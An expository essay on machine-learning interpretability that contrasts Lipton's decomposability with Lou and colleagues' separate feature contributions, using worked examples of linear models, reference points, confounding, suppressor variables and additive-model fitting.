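# Interpretability as decomposability: reading a model through the separate contributions of its features

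## Understanding a whole model, its parts, or its training

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers have never agreed on a technical definition, and they use the word for several properties that a model can have separately. One of these is decomposability, which means that a person can understand the model because each of its parts makes sense on its own. A model has a narrower property, separate contributions, when someone can state how each input affects the output without mentioning the other inputs. Writers often treat the two properties as one, although a model can have either without the other. Interest in interpretability comes largely from medicine, criminal justice and finance, where people are accountable for decisions based partly on a model's output.

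### A model with two features

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how many days a new patient will stay. Its records give the age of each past patient, whether the patient came by ambulance, and how long the stay turned out to be. A model is a rule that turns the age and the manner of arrival into an estimate of the stay. One such rule is

days = 1 + 0.05 × age + 2 × ambulance

where "ambulance" is 1 for a patient who came by ambulance and 0 for anyone else. Age and ambulance are the model's features, which is to say its input variables. The numbers 1, 0.05 and 2 are its parameters. Training is the procedure that picks the parameters, usually by looking for the values that bring the estimates closest to the stays on record. Prediction is the use of the finished rule on a new case: for a 60-year-old who came by ambulance it gives 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 days.

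This model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's weight, and adds up the results. Coming by ambulance therefore adds two days to the output for every patient, young or old, compared with walking in. Those two days are the feature's contribution, the amount it adds relative to a stated reference point. A neural network repeats similar arithmetic in many layers, with nonlinear functions applied between them. It may have billions of parameters, and none of them alone gives a feature's effect on the output, as the weight of 2 does here.

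### What an accuracy score leaves out

The usual test of such a rule is to run it on patients whose records were not used in training and count the errors. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this test needs only the predictions and the true outcomes, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something the test doesn't measure. He traced the demand for interpretation to a mismatch between the formal objective of training, which is good predictions on held-out data, and the real consequences of using a model.

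A hiring algorithm shows the mismatch. An employer wants hires that are productive, ethical and lawful, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to maximise. A less obvious example, which Lipton takes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true, and no score on the old records could have revealed this problem.

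Many papers give trust as the reason for wanting interpretability. Lipton doubts this reason if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, because a sufficiently accurate model could then be trusted without interpretation. Trust is a separate concern only when the formal objective differs from the real one. For example, police might rely on a model to forecast recorded crime accurately and still distrust it, because the records are racially biased and because sending patrols where the model predicts crime will produce more records from the same streets.

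Lipton sorts the proposed approaches to interpretability into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else a person can learn from a trained model, often without seeing how it works. Examples are a sentence generated to accompany a prediction, a heat map of the pixels that would most change an image classifier's output, or a list of the past cases that the model treats as most similar. These methods can be applied to opaque models without reducing their accuracy. They are also the only kind of interpretability that people offer about themselves, since people may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it. Post-hoc explanations therefore call for caution, because a method tuned to please its audience can produce a plausible but false account. The two groups overlap in places. Lipton conceded in 2016 that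 some post-hoc analyses are meant to show what individual parameters do, which is an aim of transparency.

The revised text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018, omits that concession. The core definitions are almost word for word the same. Lipton removed the flat statement that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning", though he still calls the term ill-defined. His remarks on post-hoc methods are sharper, and he complains that the literature has "dodged the issue of correctness". He also reversed one claim. In 2016 he wrote that the tricks people use to raise a credit score, such as asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same, do not change their ability to repay. In 2018 he wrote that they may, which looks like an editing slip.

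Both versions distinguish three kinds of transparency, which Lipton calls simulatability (for the entire model), decomposability (for its individual components) and algorithmic transparency (for the algorithm that trained it).

### Simulatability: the whole model at once

A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practical terms, Lipton says that a person given the input and the parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The hospital rule easily meets this standard, and any linear model with few terms more or less meets it too. This fits the common view that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones. The lasso, a training method that pushes many weights to exactly zero, is popular partly for this reason.

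However, a large model may need little computation for a single prediction. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. If every path through the tree has 20 questions, the tree contains 1,048,575 questions, but each prediction uses only 20 of them. A person could work through any one prediction by hand but could not hold the whole tree in mind. In a linear model, by contrast, every prediction uses every nonzero weight. Lipton concludes that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single output.

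Lipton's main doubt is that "reasonable" is subjective. Because human working capacity is small, people's judgments of what is reasonable can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. But that is enough to rule out the idea that some families of model are interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

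A person can correctly follow every step of a decision tree small enough to simulate and still not learn which steps made the difference to the prediction. Suppose the hospital expects a long stay for anyone who comes by ambulance, and also for anyone over 65 with a fever. The smallest tree for this rule asks about the ambulance first and, if the answer is no, asks about age and then fever. A 70-year-old who walks in with a fever follows the path "no ambulance, over 65, fever" to the prediction of a long stay. The "no ambulance" condition is unnecessary, since the prediction would be the same if the patient had come by ambulance. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that the number of unnecessary conditions can be arbitrarily large compared with the number the prediction needs. They also found such conditions almost everywhere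 they looked, including in published textbook trees and in trees that an algorithm had optimised to be as small as possible. They point out that in medicine, unnecessary conditions may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter, and they give fast algorithms for removing them.

"Simulatability" has also acquired another meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) follows earlier work in using the word for how well someone can predict a model's outputs after reading explanations of it. This describes the explanations and their readers, so a huge neural network with good explanations could score well even though no one could ever work through its arithmetic by hand.

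### Decomposability: each part on its own

Lipton's second notion of transparency is decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation in a model "admits an intuitive explanation". A node in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The parameters of a linear model might represent the strength of association between each feature and the outcome. The model's size does not matter, so a tree with a million questions could qualify if every question made sense to a reader.

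For Lipton, decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable, which rules out some models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Lipton also warns against relying on an intuitive reading of a part, since it may be wrong or unstable. For instance, the weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on which other features the modeller includes.

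### Algorithmic transparency: the training procedure

A person may also understand the procedure that produced a model, even without understanding the model itself. Lipton's example is again linear. In the simplest case, a model with one feature x and one weight w estimates an outcome y as wx. The total squared error over the training cases is Σ(y − wx)², which as a function of w is a parabola with a single lowest point at w = Σxy / Σx². If there are two training cases, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 3), that point is at w = 8/5, or 1.6. Any procedure that succeeds in minimizing the error must end there, whatever value it starts from. With more features, the parabola becomes a bowl in more dimensions, which still has a single lowest point as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

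This guarantee is useful when a system retrains itself on data that nobody has inspected, because its operators know in advance that training will converge, and to what kind of solution. Neural networks are trained with powerful heuristics, but Lipton complained that no one could guarantee in advance that these would work on a new problem. The solution is also not unique. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, can change the network's list of parameters without changing the function it computes.

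Decision trees do well on the other two scopes but less well on this one. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in all cases. The usual training method is greedy, which means it picks the question that looks best at each point and does not go back. This procedure is easy to describe, but it may not find the best tree. Newer methods search for provably optimal trees, but they take longer. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that one such search took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary greedy training.

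Algorithmic transparency also leaves much unexplained. A proof that training ends at a unique set of 10,000 weights does not help anyone understand what those weights mean. Lipton ends the discussion of transparency by remarking that people have none of its three forms, yet society entrusts most decisions to them.

### Two definitions that do not accord

Lipton did not present decomposability as a new idea. Both versions of the essay state that it accords with "intelligibility" as an earlier paper had described it. That paper is by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, and its definition is short: a model is interpretable when "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model". They add that this permits any relationship, however complicated, between a single feature and the output, and that it excludes models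 with complex interactions between features. Their models accordingly have the form

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve, or shape function, that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values, and g is a fixed transformation of the output. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. The hospital's linear rule is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

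The two definitions overlap on that rule, which is perhaps why they seemed to accord. But Lipton's condition is about whether the parts mean something to a reader, and the condition that Lou and colleagues set is about how the features combine. A small decision tree separates them. Let it have two questions, "Is the patient over 65?" and "Did the patient come by ambulance?", and let it predict these stays:

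| | Came by ambulance | Walked in |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 9 days | 4 days |
| 65 or under | 3 days | 2 days |

Every part of the tree has a plain meaning, since the questions are in ordinary English and each prediction could be the average stay of the past patients in that group. The tree is therefore decomposable by Lipton's definition. But its features don't make separate contributions, because the effect of arriving by ambulance depends on the patient's age. It adds five days to the predicted stay for old patients and one day for young ones. If the prediction were a sum of one curve for age and another for ambulance arrival, arriving by ambulance would add the same number of days at every age.

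The equation in the 2012 definition has no term with two features, so it rules out even an interaction between two features, though the wording excludes only "complex" interactions and could be read to allow one that simple. Trees in practical use also often have many questions along a path, so the effect of the last one depends on all the others. Lou and colleagues do build trees into their additive models, but each of those trees draws the curve for a single feature and so contains no interactions. By contrast, they describe ensembles of trees that use all the features at once as so complex that they are nearly impossible to interpret.

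*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a definition of decomposability that it attributes to Lipton. The definition requires that each part of the model has a clear human meaning and that its contribution to the prediction "can be inspected in isolation". Only the first requirement is Lipton's. The paper argues that decision trees qualify because their splits localise the contributions of features, but its own test case is evidence against this. To detect the motif TATA, a model has to use several positions together, and a standard tree that splits on one position at a time had to grow deep to fit the training sequences and still did poorly on new ones. In such a tree, whether a T at a given position affects the prediction depends on its neighbours. The paper's method uses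 a language model to propose richer features for each split, such as the percentage of G and C in the first 20 positions. These splits are far more meaningful to a biologist, which helps with Lipton's requirement, but what each one adds to the prediction still depends on the path that leads to it.

Conversely, a model of real data can have separate contributions without meaningful parts. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, describe an additive model in which a small neural network draws the curve for each feature. One of their datasets holds 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are frauds. For confidentiality, its publishers released only the time and amount of each transaction in their original form. The other features come from principal component analysis, which turns the original columns into weighted mixtures of them. The model handles this data well,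 and its curves show exactly how much each feature adds to the fraud score at every value, but no one outside the bank can tell what those mixed features are. In *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (2020), researchers who tried a different kind of model on the same transactions conceded that they "cannot interpret features meaningfully".

Agarwal and colleagues seem to have both definitions in mind without choosing between them. They grant in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their features are. Yet when they discuss the fraud data, they take the result as a sign that such models can be accurate and intelligible on large datasets. That claim is defensible if "intelligible" has the meaning Lou and colleagues gave it, but it is false of this dataset by Lipton's definition.

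Even when an additive model's features are easy to understand, the model may not meet Lipton's definition of decomposability, which covers every parameter and every calculation. In one configuration that Agarwal and colleagues used, the network behind each feature's curve has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters. None of these parameters has an intuitive explanation, although the curve they jointly produce may be clear. The model therefore fails a strict reading of the definition, even when the feature is a patient's age, but passes if the whole curve counts as one part. Lipton does not specify how finely to divide a model before judging whether its parts make sense, so the definition does not settle whether additive models are decomposable.

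### Whether one scope contains another

Surveys of the field often arrange Lipton's scopes as levels. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) reports as settled that they form a hierarchy in which each level "encompasses the characteristics of the preceding one". The usual version of the claim puts simulatability at the top, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. (The malware survey lists simulatability first, so its sentence, taken literally, runs the other way.)

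A model can be simulatable without being decomposable in Lipton's sense. Suppose the output is 2 × x₁₇ + 3 × x₄₂ − 1, where x₁₇ and x₄₂ are two columns from a file with no labels. If x₁₇ is 1 and x₄₂ is 0.5, the output is 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. A schoolchild can hold the whole model in mind and work out any prediction in seconds, so it is simulatable. It is not decomposable in Lipton's sense because nobody knows what its inputs mean, even though each input makes a separate contribution to the output. The formula also doesn't show whether the model is algorithmically transparent, because the 2, the 3 and the −1 could be the unique solution of a least-squares problem, the best of a few thousand random guesses, or somebody's hunch.

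Changing the definitions can save the hierarchy. If simulating a model must include understanding what its inputs stand for, then a model with unlabelled columns is not simulatable and is no longer a counterexample. But this makes decomposability part of simulatability by definition, which Lipton, who writes of stepping through calculations, does not do. The link to algorithmic transparency needs a larger change. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* defines that term as clarity about how a model gets from an input to an output, and Billa and colleagues likewise require that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Every simulatable model trivially meets these definitions, since to simulate a model is to follow that process. But they leave out what Lipton meant by the term, which was transparency of the learning algorithm.

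Understanding how a model is trained also does not guarantee understanding the whole model or its parts. A linear model with 50,000 engineered features has a well-understood training procedure, but it is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

The same drift appears in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues, which labels each method with one primary dimension. Decision trees count as simulatable, with their depth capped to keep them so. Linear and additive models count as decomposable because a person can analyse their weights or curves independently, a reason closer to Lou and colleagues than to Lipton. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by looking up the most similar stored cases, counts as algorithmically transparent, although that term concerns training and the method has almost none. The labels are useful for sorting the methods but are a poor guide to what Lipton's definitions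 would imply for the same models.

### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton challenges the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He concludes in both versions of the paper that linear models are not strictly more interpretable, because the answer depends on which notion of interpretability is used. The claim seems uncontroversial for algorithmic transparency. But a linear model loses its advantage in simulatability once it has too many features, and in decomposability when its features are heavily engineered, as they often must be for it to match a network that works on nearly raw data. Someone choosing between the two may therefore have to trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability.

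*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability precisely. One class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question about a model's predictions, if a computer can answer that question with fundamentally less work. The paper assumes that all features are yes-or-no and considers three questions: how few features one would have to flip to change a decision, how small a set of the input's features is enough to guarantee the decision, and how many ways of filling in a partly specified input lead to a yes. The second question is easy to answer for linear models. Suppose a rule flags a patient whenever 3a + b + c is at least 3, and a patient has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. Then a = 1 is enough to guarantee the flag, because the total reaches 3 whatever b and c are. In general, one ranks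 the features by how strongly they push towards the decision and checks whether the top few are enough.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees it | hard (NP-complete) | easy | harder still |
| Number of completions that give a yes | easy | hard (#P-complete) | hard (#P-complete) |

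"Easy" means that the work grows no faster than a power of the model's size, and the gaps rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Two of the questions are easier for linear models than for neural networks. Exact counting is hard for both, but a fast approximation exists for linear models and, under similar assumptions, none exists for networks. Trees and linear models are each easy on one question that is hard for the other. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single predictions to the model as a whole. It shows that for linear models, finding a smallest sufficient set of features is easy for one input but intractable when the set has to suffice for every input.

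Barceló and colleagues note that most definitions of interpretability refer to human understanding and that their own ranking depends on which questions one picks, and they do not present their notion as the right one. Their theorems are informative because the definition is stated first, as Lipton asked of every claim in the field. Someone who claims that a model is transparent can then show directly that it meets the chosen definition, while someone who makes a claim about a post-hoc method has to name an objective and give evidence that the method achieves it.

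## How a linear model splits a prediction into contributions

A linear model computes its output as

output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the value of a feature, each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant called the intercept. The hospital rule has this form, with an intercept of 1. To find the effect of raising x₁ by an amount d, subtract the old output from the new one. The intercept and the terms for all the other features appear in both and cancel, which leaves w₁d. The effect can therefore be stated without knowing anything else about the patient.

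The starting value of x₁ has also dropped out, so the same change in x₁ has the same effect everywhere. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that only linear models have this property. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to small changes around one case knows how it responds around every case. This isn't true of a decision tree, because its predictions for one group of patients don't show what it will predict for another. Räz calls the fact that the contributions add up "a weak form of decomposability".

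### Contributions need a reference point

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient will develop some disease:

log odds = −4 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × smoker

The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the disease, and "smoker" is 1 or 0. A 60-year-old smoker has log odds of −4 + 3 + 0.8 = −0.2, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45.

The obvious figure for the contribution of age is 0.05 × 60 = 3.0. But this compares the patient with a newborn, and the training data may not have included any. If the mean age of the patients is 50, it is more natural to ask what being 60 adds compared with being 50, and the answer is 0.5. Compared with a patient of 70, it is −0.5. All three figures are correct, because the starting value changes to match:

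| Reference patient | Starting value | Age | Smoking | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker aged 0 | −4.0 | +3.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Non-smoker aged 50 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Non-smoker aged 70 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

In the first row, age looks nearly four times as important as smoking. In the second it looks less important, and in the third it counts in the patient's favour. Saying "age was the main reason for this prediction" therefore means little unless the speaker names the reference. Comparisons between two patients don't depend on the reference, because a ten-year difference in age contributes 0.5 in every row.

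A common convention is to measure each feature from its mean μ, so that its contribution is w(x − μ). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) both use this formula for linear models. If a fifth of the patients smoke, the mean of "smoker" is 0.2, so with a weight of 0.8 a smoker gets a contribution of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a non-smoker gets −0.16. The reference patient therefore has a smoker value of 0.2, which is odd because a real patient's value is either 0 or 1. The contributions also depend on who the other patients are. At a clinic where the mean age is 70, the model's prediction for the same 60-year-old is unchanged, but the contribution of age is now negative.

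### Adding up in log odds, but not in probability

The contributions in this model add up only on the scale of log odds. Adding one point of log odds multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by e, or about 2.7. The same contribution therefore raises one patient's risk by about 13 percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.23, and another's by about 23, from 0.50 to 0.73.

Smoking adds 0.8 to everyone's log odds, but how much it raises their probability depends on their age, even though the model's formula contains no interaction term. At age 60, smoking raises the risk from about 27% to 45%, and at 30 from about 8% to 15%.

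There is also no obvious way to divide the probability itself between the features. The model gives a non-smoker of 50 a risk of 18% and the smoker of 60 a risk of 45%, a difference of 27 percentage points. If the age changes first, age accounts for 9 points and smoking for 18. If smoking changes first, age accounts for 12 and smoking for 15. In log odds, the order makes no difference. Perhaps the simplest accurate statement for a general reader is that smoking multiplies the odds by about 2.2 at any age, though few people find odds intuitive.

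### What a weight means

The weight of 0.8 is the difference in the model's output between a smoker and a non-smoker of the same age. Smokers and non-smokers in general may also differ in age, so the overall difference between the two groups may not be 0.8. The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* calls the same-age comparison conditional and the overall comparison marginal. Only the other features in the model are held fixed, so the meaning of a weight depends on which features the modeller included.

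Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that weights are fragile with respect to both preprocessing and feature selection. Some of the changes due to preprocessing are harmless. If age is recorded in decades, its weight becomes 0.5 instead of 0.05, and its contribution stays the same. If the records have a column for "non-smoker" instead of "smoker", the same model becomes

log odds = −3.2 + 0.05 × age − 0.8 × non-smoker

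Every prediction is unchanged, but the weight has switched sign, and a smoker's contribution measured from zero has fallen from 0.8 to 0. Measured from the mean, it is still 0.64, which is one advantage of that convention. Other changes do alter the model. For example, the lasso penalises large weights, so changing the units can affect which features it keeps.

Feature selection can also change the weights. In Lipton's flu example, including old age, infancy or immune deficiency as a feature can flip the sign of the weight on vaccination. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients under 65 and 1,000 who are older, and the older patients are much more likely to be vaccinated.

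| Share who catch flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% (4 of 200) | 4% (32 of 800) |
| 65 or over | 10% (80 of 800) | 12% (24 of 200) |
| Everyone | 8.4% | 5.6% |

With both features available, the linear model that fits best is

risk in % = 4 + 8 × older − 2 × vaccinated

With vaccination alone, it is

risk in % = 5.6 + 2.8 × vaccinated

Removing age from the model changes the weight on "vaccinated" from −2 to +2.8, because the weight now includes part of the effect of age. Older people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, and being older adds 8 points, so the weight rises by 8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.8. Both weights correctly describe the clinic's records, but −2 is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group, while +2.8 is the difference between all vaccinated and all unvaccinated people.

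Real studies show the same reversal. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 observational studies of flu vaccination. In one, on elderly patients in Britain, the unadjusted odds ratio for hospital admission with flu or pneumonia was 1.18, which made the vaccine look harmful. Adjusting for age, risk status and repeat prescriptions lowered it to 0.79, which changed the weight in log odds from about +0.17 to −0.24. For deaths from respiratory causes, adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.32 to 0.88.

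In most of the studies in the review, vaccination looked protective before adjustment, and adjustment did not reverse the association. On average, adjustment strengthened the apparent effect by 12% for deaths from all causes and 9% for hospital admissions. *Association of Influenza Vaccination and Prognosis in Patients Testing Positive to SARS-COV-2* (2021), an Italian study of people with COVID-19, found that those vaccinated against flu had 2.36 times the risk of death of those who were not, but only 1.06 times after adjustment for age and sex.

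Even a model with many features may not arrive at the true effect of the vaccine. Nine of the 23 studies in the review still found a statistically significant benefit outside the flu season, when hardly any virus is circulating and the vaccine should have no effect. Remschmidt and colleagues attribute this to healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated, in ways that the recorded features did not capture. This bias makes the vaccine look better than it is, while the vaccination of people with chronic illnesses makes it look worse. The reviewers concluded that they could not tell whether the adjusted figures were too high or too low.

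### Weights on features unrelated to the outcome

A feature can also have a large weight and no association with the outcome at all. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple derivation with two channels of a brain recording. Channel 1 contains the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 contains only the disturbance:

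x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal and the disturbance are unrelated, so channel 2 alone is useless for estimating s. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly. If s is 3 and d is 5, the model receives 8 and 5 and returns 3. The two weights are equal in magnitude, so someone who read them as a map of where the signal is would wrongly conclude that channel 2 contains it. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut.

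The cancellation can be imperfect. In the same paper's second example, two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the best linear combination, which gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The factor of two partly reflects units, because channel 2 varies less. Per standard deviation within a class, channel 2's weight is about three quarters of channel 1's, which is still large for a feature with no information about the class.

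Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the best weights for a general version of this problem. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only the first feature is related to the class. The weights are then in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only when the noise in the two features is uncorrelated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. These results show that suppressors can get large weights, but not how often they do in practice, which depends on how much noise the features share.

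A medical example comes from Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure and not to age, but that normal blood pressure rises with age. To put invented numbers on it, let the normal value be 100 + 0.5 × age, and let the risk depend only on the excess over normal:

excess = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

Age now has a negative weight, although the disease is equally common at every age. The weight is accurate when blood pressure is held fixed, because a pressure of 140 is 20 above normal for a 40-year-old and exactly normal for an 80-year-old. A doctor who overlooks the condition "at the same blood pressure" might wrongly conclude that age protects against the disease.

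The example also shows that "changing a feature" can mean two things. If a clerk changes the age in the record from 40 to 50, the computed excess falls by 5. If the patient grows ten years older and their blood pressure rises as normal, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same. The weight describes the clerk's change. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. In hiring, for instance, we can't tell from the weight on sex alone whether the model exploits sex to predict performance or removes an irrelevant difference between the sexes from some other feature.

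The 2013 paper's remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the two-channel example the output is s, which is unrelated to x₂, so channel 2 correctly gets zero. Neuroscientists still use this transformation, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026). But the resulting numbers are not contributions, since they don't add up to any prediction. A feature with zero weight can also get a nonzero value if it is correlated with the output.

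### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

Räz replies to Lipton's point about fragile weights by distinguishing understanding *of* a model, which means grasping the function it computes, from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about the world. He accepts that the weights' dependence on feature selection is a real problem, but he treats it as a problem for understanding with a model. His own subject, which he calls functional interpretability, is only how a fixed, trained model turns inputs into outputs.

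The reply works for the clinic's two flu models. One subtracts 2 points for vaccination and the other adds 2.8, but a person can understand each model completely. Their disagreement matters only to someone who wants to know whether to get vaccinated. Suppressors don't undermine this kind of understanding either, because the model does subtract channel 2. Räz argues that functional interpretability matters in its own right, since people affected by a model's predictions need to know what it predicts before they can challenge them. He also thinks it comes first, because explaining why a model behaves as it does requires some idea of how it behaves.

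Chen and colleagues reached a similar distinction through a practical test, comparing w(x − μ) with a rule that shares credit among correlated features. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by each rule, then reset them to the mean one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used the w(x − μ) ranking. This was bound to happen, since resetting a feature to its mean removes exactly w(x − μ) from the output, but it confirms that the formula suits an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

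The paper's other test measured how well each rule finds the genes that affect a drug response. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them, and a lasso model trained to predict that response. The rival rule found more of the 40 genes. The lasso tends to use one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a faithful account of the model leaves out genes that a biologist would want to test. The paper concludes that neither rule is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

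Many people want interpretable models so that they can learn about the world, and Räz's reply does not address this. Haufe and colleagues list finding faults in the data, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on, and argue that none of these is possible from the model's function alone. They point out that the same weights can cancel noise when the features are correlated and combine separate pieces of evidence when the features are independent. The function is identical in both cases, so understanding it cannot reveal which one applies. They conclude that even the simplest models have no unambiguous interpretation without knowledge of how the data arose.

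This conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover functional interpretability, though Räz could accept it for everything else. Someone who reads the weights can say from the formula alone that the model adds 0.8 to the log odds of smokers. To say that smoking raises the risk, they need evidence about people, which even an easily read formula cannot provide.

Räz's reply is less convincing on another of Lipton's objections, that linear models often need heavily engineered features to be accurate. He treats this too as a matter of understanding the world with the model. But readers who can't tell what an input stands for have a problem before they ask anything about the world. They may understand the function in Räz's mathematical sense, but they couldn't explain to a patient what information the model had used.

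## Additive models, which give each feature its own curve

A linear model has to treat ten extra years of age as the same change at 20 and at 70. Many real effects don't behave like that. The risk of dying from pneumonia, in a study described below, stays flat until about 50 and climbs steeply from the mid-sixties. Additive models allow for this by replacing each straight line with a curve. With the intercept b written separately, their formula is

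g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome for someone with the given features. If the outcome is the length of a hospital stay, E[y] is the average stay of patients with those features, and g leaves it unchanged. If the outcome is death, coded as 1 or 0, E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds. Each shape function f may rise, fall, level off or jump.

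As in a linear model, the contributions are separate, so changing a patient's age from 50 to 70 changes the sum by f(70) − f(50), whatever the values of the other features. But no single weight summarises a feature, so the reader has to read each effect off the graph.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) traces these models to 1986 work by the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. Machine-learning work on them largely starts with Lou and colleagues, who in 2012 compared existing ways of fitting the curves and added a new one based on decision trees. One of their datasets gives the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. Strength rises almost in a straight line with cement, but it follows complicated curves for water and for the concrete's age, so a linear model's slopes for those two features would mislead anyone who read them as the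 features' effects.

### Fitting the curves

When features are correlated, fitting each curve separately to the raw data gives the wrong answer. Suppose a hospital has records of eight patients:

| | Walked in | Came by ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 3 patients, 2 days each | 1 patient, 4 days |
| 65 or over | 1 patient, 6 days | 3 patients, 8 days each |

Patients 65 or over stayed four days longer than younger patients in both columns, and patients who came by ambulance stayed two days longer than the others in both rows. The overall averages for the two age groups differ by five days (7.5 against 2.5) instead of four because a larger share of the older patients came by ambulance.

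The classical remedy is an algorithm called backfitting. It sets b to the overall average, here 5 days, starts with every curve at zero, and then takes the features in turn:

1. Fit the age curve to what is left of each stay after subtracting b. This gives −2.5 for younger patients and +2.5 for older ones.
2. Fit the arrival curve to what is left after subtracting b and the age curve. This gives −0.75 for walking in and +0.75 for the ambulance.
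3. Throw away the age curve and fit a new one to what is left after subtracting b and the arrival curve. This gives −2.125 and +2.125.
4. Do the same for the arrival curve, which gives about −0.94 and +0.94, and keep going round until nothing changes.

The values settle at −2 and +2 for age and −1 and +1 for arrival, which reproduce all eight stays. For example, the model predicts 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 days for an older patient who walked in. The first pass overestimated the effect of age, and each later pass corrected about three quarters of the remaining error.

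For a feature with many values, the algorithm must fit a curve to the leftovers. Statisticians have usually used splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. A penalty on bending controls the smoothness. A very large penalty makes the spline a straight line, while a very small one lets it follow every wobble in the data.

Lou and colleagues preferred gradient boosting that cycles over the features. At each turn, it computes the current errors, fits a tiny decision tree to them using one feature alone, and adds that tree to the feature's existing curve rather than replacing the curve. In the eight-patient example, at the second turn for age, the model's predictions for younger patients are still too low by 0.375 days on average, so the new tree raises the age curve for them from −2.5 to −2.125, the same figure as in backfitting.

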